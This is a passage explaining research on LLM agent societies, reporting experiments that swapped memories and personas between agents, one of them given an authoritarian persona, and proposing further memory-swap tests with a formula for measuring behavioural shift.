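Alisch and colleagues also tested where an agent's character is stored. In a separate run, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved copies of the agents at intervals, exchanged memories between the authoritarian agent and 20 ordinary ones, and gave the altered copies 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behavior. The next table shows how far each combination was from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the farthest that the unaltered authoritarian agent ever got:

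| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Replacing either an agent's memory or its persona with another agent's moved it about 60% of the way toward the donor, and memory had a slightly larger effect. The score measures distance but not direction, so the agent could in principle have changed in some other way, but the altered agents lie between the two originals on the published map.

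That is a large effect for text the agents had written themselves, but the donor memory came from an agent with an authoritarian persona, so it passed on much of that persona in different words. All 20 exchanges also used the same extreme donor and the same model. Memories from agents without personas would differ less, and exchanging them might have a much smaller effect.

The researchers then exchanged memories and conversation histories between agents in a running world and let it continue for 24 hours. In one case, an ordinary agent received the authoritarian agent's record and, like the donor, took no action. But the donor had already fallen silent, which is an easy behavior to reproduce.

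A second exchange, between two active agents called Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages to other agents when it had Leonard's record, compared with 53 in a continuation without the exchange. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages without the exchange and none after it. She instead sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now had his record. That is far fewer than 574, but she was evidently responding to how the account behaved and not just to its name.

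An exchange between clones could test whether individuality without personas resides in memory. Unlike the swap suggested earlier for questionnaire scores, it would measure behavior in a running world. The experimenter would run the saved world onward twice, once with two agents' memories exchanged and once unaltered. For any behavior, the recipient's shift toward the donor is

shift = (after exchange − own control) / (donor's control − own control)

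For example, suppose one agent stands still in 20% of its moves in the unaltered world and another in 60%. If the first stands still in 52% of its moves after receiving the second's memory, the shift is 32/40 = 0.8, and most of the difference was in the memory. A shift near zero would mean that the name, position or neighbors produced the difference. The experimenter would need to run each version several times, because random draws also make repeated continuations differ.

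Agents 3 and 9 from the Tokyo grid would be a good pair for a memory swap. Both were alone at the end, but only Agent 9 often stood still, so the current presence of other agents can't explain the difference. The experimenter would first have to correct any coordinates and names in the two memory summaries. If Agent 3 began to stand still with Agent 9's memory, and kept doing so through another 100 steps of memory rewriting, the habit would be stored in the memory and durable. If the effect vanished after a few steps, the memory would have held only a temporary plan.

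Swapping memories within and between groups would also separate an individual's character from its group's. An agent from the cave group would probably start talking about treasure if it received a memory from the treasure group, but this would show only that memories contain a group's shared story. Two members of the cave group already share a story, so if they swapped memories and each began to behave like the other, the difference between them would be individual.
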